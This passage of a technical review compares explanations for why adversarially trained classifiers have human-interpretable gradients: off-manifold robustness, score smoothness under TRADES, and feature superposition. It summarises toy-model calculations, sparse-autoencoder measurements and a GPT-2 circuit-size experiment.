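The Bayes-optimal classifier's output does not depend on anything in a picture that is unrelated to the label. If cats and dogs appear against the same backgrounds, for instance, the background doesn't help to tell them apart. Srinivas and colleagues call the useful part of a picture the signal and the rest the distractor. They prove that the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient lies entirely in the signal, and hypothesise that people find a model's gradients meaningful exactly when those gradients also lie entirely in the signal.

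To test the idea, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several defences, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, and measured how the classifiers responded to noise on and off it. They also scored how closely each classifier's gradient resembled the change that a diffusion model would make to turn the picture into a more typical example of its class. As the defence got stronger, the classifiers passed through three regimes:

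- Weak robustness: the classifier is accurate but still too sensitive to off-manifold noise, and its gradients look noisy.
- Bayes-aligned robustness: the classifier has become much less sensitive to off-manifold noise, while its response to on-manifold noise has hardly changed. It is still accurate, and its gradients are most like the diffusion model's changes.
- Excessive robustness: the classifier also ignores realistic changes. Its accuracy falls sharply, and its gradients become less like the diffusion model's changes.

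The pattern was similar across defences, and gradients on small ImageNet pictures also got better and then worse. In another test, Srinivas and colleagues added a letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network.

The rise and fall is good evidence for this account, because it isn't obvious that gradients should get worse when a model becomes too robust. However, the resemblance was scored by a network, not by people. The diffusion model's changes can also include the background, so the score can't show whether the gradient lies in the signal. In some datasets there is nothing to separate from the signal, because the background is plain black, as in ordinary MNIST, or may itself help to predict the label, as in a dataset with many varied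 classes.

The relabelled pictures raise a harder problem, because if photographs contain predictive patterns that people can't see, the best possible classifier would use them and they would appear in its gradient. Srinivas and colleagues define their classifier on pictures with added noise, which would hide the faintest patterns. The best classifier then depends on how much noise they add, and the remaining patterns may not be the ones people use.

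Even so, this account gives the clearest reason to expect reasonable errors. An attack on a Bayes-aligned model should pass through realistic images, and the model should change its label when another class becomes more probable. People would often agree with the new label. An excessively robust model would instead keep the old label after people had changed their minds, as in the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues.

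### Smooth scores and the position of the boundary

Helland and VanHoudnos propose a simpler explanation that doesn't require a model to have any human-like features. They argue that the ordinary loss turns the decision boundary to separate the classes, while the gradient penalty implicit in adversarial training smooths the model's scores. When the scores are smooth, an attacker who repeatedly follows the gradient is less likely to get stuck before reaching an image that resembles the training images.

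One experiment trained eight versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For each version, it started from random noise and followed the gradient towards each class for 2,048 steps, with no limit on the total change to the image.

| Training | What the pictures looked like |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mostly noise |
| Defensive distillation | Some patterns, but rarely enough to name the class |
| Two kinds of gradient penalty | Recognisable parts, such as tyres, antler-like shapes, or a mast and water |
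| Three kinds of adversarial training | The most recognisable objects, including a dog, a deer and a truck |
| Almost entirely smoothness | Nothing recognisable |

The model in the last row used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that separates the two parts of the explanation:

$$L\big(y,f(x)\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term depends on the correct label. The second only rewards the model for giving the same answer to the original and altered pictures, so a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on smoothness. With $\beta=6$, TRADES produced the most robust model that Helland and VanHoudnos tested, but its pictures seemed less recognisable than those from the other two kinds of adversarial training. With $\beta=10{,}000$, the model classified every picture as a ship, so no alteration could change its answer and its gradient gave no useful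 direction for changing a picture.

Smoothness alone is therefore not enough, but the test is extreme because a model that always gives the same answer has no decision boundary. Testing values of $\beta$ between 6 and 10,000 would be more informative. Helland and VanHoudnos also themselves judged the pictures, and they trained every version from the same random start.

The main weakness of this account is that it doesn't explain why a smooth gradient should show a dog rather than some other smooth pattern. Ordinary training also separates the classes, so the position of the boundary can't be what distinguishes robust models. Helland and VanHoudnos suggest that it points the gradient towards typical training pictures, but they don't show this. The argument about realistic pictures is an attempt to fill that gap.

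One of their observations shows how a picture can be recognisable without matching a human category. Attacks towards the horse class often produced a rider as well as a horse, and about 20% of the horse photographs in CIFAR-10 include a rider. A rider helps to predict the label "horse", but people don't think of riders as parts of horses. If adversarial training provides only smoothness and separation of the classes, people should recognise pieces of the target after a large enough change, but the model's boundary between two classes need not lie where people would put it.

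### Features that share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. A feature here is a property that a network represents as a direction in one of its layers. Sharing dimensions works well as long as few features are active at once, but activating one feature partly activates others, which is called interference.

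*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that interference between features that share neurons may be the main reason networks are easy to attack. An attacker could change one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones, which would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise. Interference would also make networks hard to interpret, because a neuron that represents many features has no single meaning.

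Their toy model compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a smaller layer $h$ and then tries to recover it:

$$h=Wx \qquad\qquad x'=\operatorname{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose five features share two dimensions, as arrows of length 1 spaced 72° apart. Before the bias $b$ and ReLU, the recovered value of the first feature is

$$x_1+0.31\,(x_2+x_5)-0.81\,(x_3+x_4)$$

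If only feature 2 is active, with a value of 1, feature 1 appears to have a value of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes this error, but an attacker can change several features together. With an l2 budget of 0.5, changing feature 1 alone moves its recovered value by 0.5. Spreading the same budget over all five features in proportion to the numbers above moves it by $0.5\times\sqrt{2.5}$, or 0.79, and most of the squared change is in the other features. In general, when $k$ features are spread evenly over $n$ dimensions, spreading the budget this way multiplies the attack's effect by $\sqrt{k/n}$.

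Gorton and Lewis used 100 features and 20 dimensions, for which this factor would be about 2.2. They varied how often the features were active, since networks pack in more features when each is rarely active. Vulnerability rose with the amount of superposition, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the pair of models they compared closely, the undefended model had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

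The amount of superposition doesn't fully explain vulnerability to attack, even in the toy model. Vulnerability dropped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the robust models were often harder to attack than their level of superposition would suggest. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora et al., 2026) also notes that the number of features per dimension is a proxy calculated from the size of the weights.

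#### Tests in image networks

Researchers often look for superposition in real networks with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. Gorton and Lewis applied autoencoders to ImageNet ResNet-18s with l2 training budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately with the same number of active directions. A repeated gradient attack raised the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351.

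Gorton and Lewis interpret the better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer ways are easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. They also had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so these results can't show that less superposition makes the network robust.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied the final layer, where they could read each class's direction from the weights. In toy networks with fewer dimensions than classes, the perturbations that attacks found closely matched those calculated from the overlap between class directions. When a toy network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

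Stevinson and colleagues then narrowed the final layers of vision transformers trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes. When the final layer had two dimensions, overlap between classes predicted how an attack would affect the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Strong weight decay also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79, by making the network use fewer dimensions. Overlap between classes can therefore guide attacks on real classifiers, but it seems to matter much less when the final layer has enough dimensions. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

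The strongest evidence against superposition as a common cause comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They calculate each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares give $F=4$. If one feature has a 70% share and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. The paper's measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons. In toy models, where the true features were known, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual amount of superposition.

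If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this with several kinds of network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks with plenty of capacity for a simple task gained effective features as they became more robust, while networks with a harder task or less capacity lost them. A network with spare neurons might gain features without much more interference, but the result still rules out the claim that networks become robust only by storing fewer features.

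#### Connecting superposition with fragile features

Elimadi (2026) tries to connect this account to that of Ilyas and colleagues in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. He built toy data with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. The robust network had less superposition because it had fewer features to store.

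The data made this outcome almost certain. At the highest sparsity, an active weak feature had a value of about 0.19, while the attack budget works out to roughly 0.9, so an attacker could easily overwhelm any weak feature. This agrees with Chalasani and colleagues' result that adversarial training removes weight from pixels weaker than the budget, but it doesn't show that real networks lose superposition for the same reason.

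#### A test in a language model

Elimadi (2026) tested whether adversarial training makes a language model easier to decompose in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. He continued training the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small, either normally or with attacks on the numbers that represent each word or part of a word. The attack raised the normally trained model's loss by 1.64 and the most robust model's by 0.36.

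Both models still completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name more than 99% of the time. Autoencoders reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error, and 26% fewer autoencoder features were active at the relevant positions in the sentences. The robust model's activations also varied in fewer ways, which may be why they were easier to reconstruct.

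Elimadi then looked for circuits, sets of connections that can do the task when the other connections carry misleading values. The table shows how many connections each model needed to recover a given share of its normal performance. The counts come from a coarse grid, so models with equal counts may still differ slightly.

| Share of performance recovered | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
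| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model needed far fewer connections for a nearly complete account of its behaviour but more for a rough one. Three other robust models and a pair trained on different text showed the same advantage at 90% and 95%. This suggests that the link between robustness and simpler internals may not be limited to images. But the evidence comes from one small model and one closely matched task, and 2,000 connections may still be too many for a person to understand. The experiment also didn't vary superposition separately, so it can't show that reduced superposition made the circuits smaller.

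### What the accounts predict about people's judgements

None of these studies asked independent subjects to judge a model's errors, so the predictions in the table are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

| Proposed cause | Attacks beyond the training budget | Realistic pictures that divide two robust models |
|---|---|---|
| Robust features | Changes are visible, but people may not recognise the target | No reason to expect agreement with people |
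| Off-manifold robustness | People often see the target, unless the defence is too weak or too strong | Bayes-aligned models should mostly agree with people |
| Smoothness and boundary position | People recognise parts of the target | No reason to expect agreement with people |
| Less superposition | Changes look less like noise, and people recognise them if the model stores familiar features | Models may fail on unusual combinations of features |

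All four accounts are compatible with the finding that attacks on robust models can make people see a chosen animal. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, attacks on a network with a training budget of 3 did this more effectively than attacks on networks with budgets of 1 or 10. This fits the off-manifold robustness account, which predicts that alignment with people rises and then falls as robustness increases. However, a more robust network also needs larger perturbations before its own classification changes, which could explain the weaker effect at 10 even if alignment did not fall.

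Reznik and colleagues' pictures are a bigger problem for the off-manifold account. Pairs of robust models confidently gave different labels to pictures that were often clear to people, so at least one model in each pair was far from Bayes-optimal on those pictures. The account could still be right if the pictures, which blend two classes, lie off the manifold, or if the models were too weakly or too strongly defended. Measuring how those models respond to on-manifold and off-manifold noise would help check this. The other accounts are consistent with the disagreement, but mainly because they don't specify where people draw the line between classes.

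Experiments that change one proposed cause at a time would be more informative. People could judge the errors of a network trained in the ordinary way on Ilyas and colleagues' robust-feature pictures. If they found its errors as reasonable as those of the original robust network, the choice of features would probably matter more than an explicit smoothness penalty. For superposition, *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports that language models can keep their performance on a specific task when training makes their features almost perpendicular. It leaves open whether this would also make them harder to attack. Researchers could train an image classifier in the same way, then test whether it is harder to attack and whether people find its remaining errors more reasonable.
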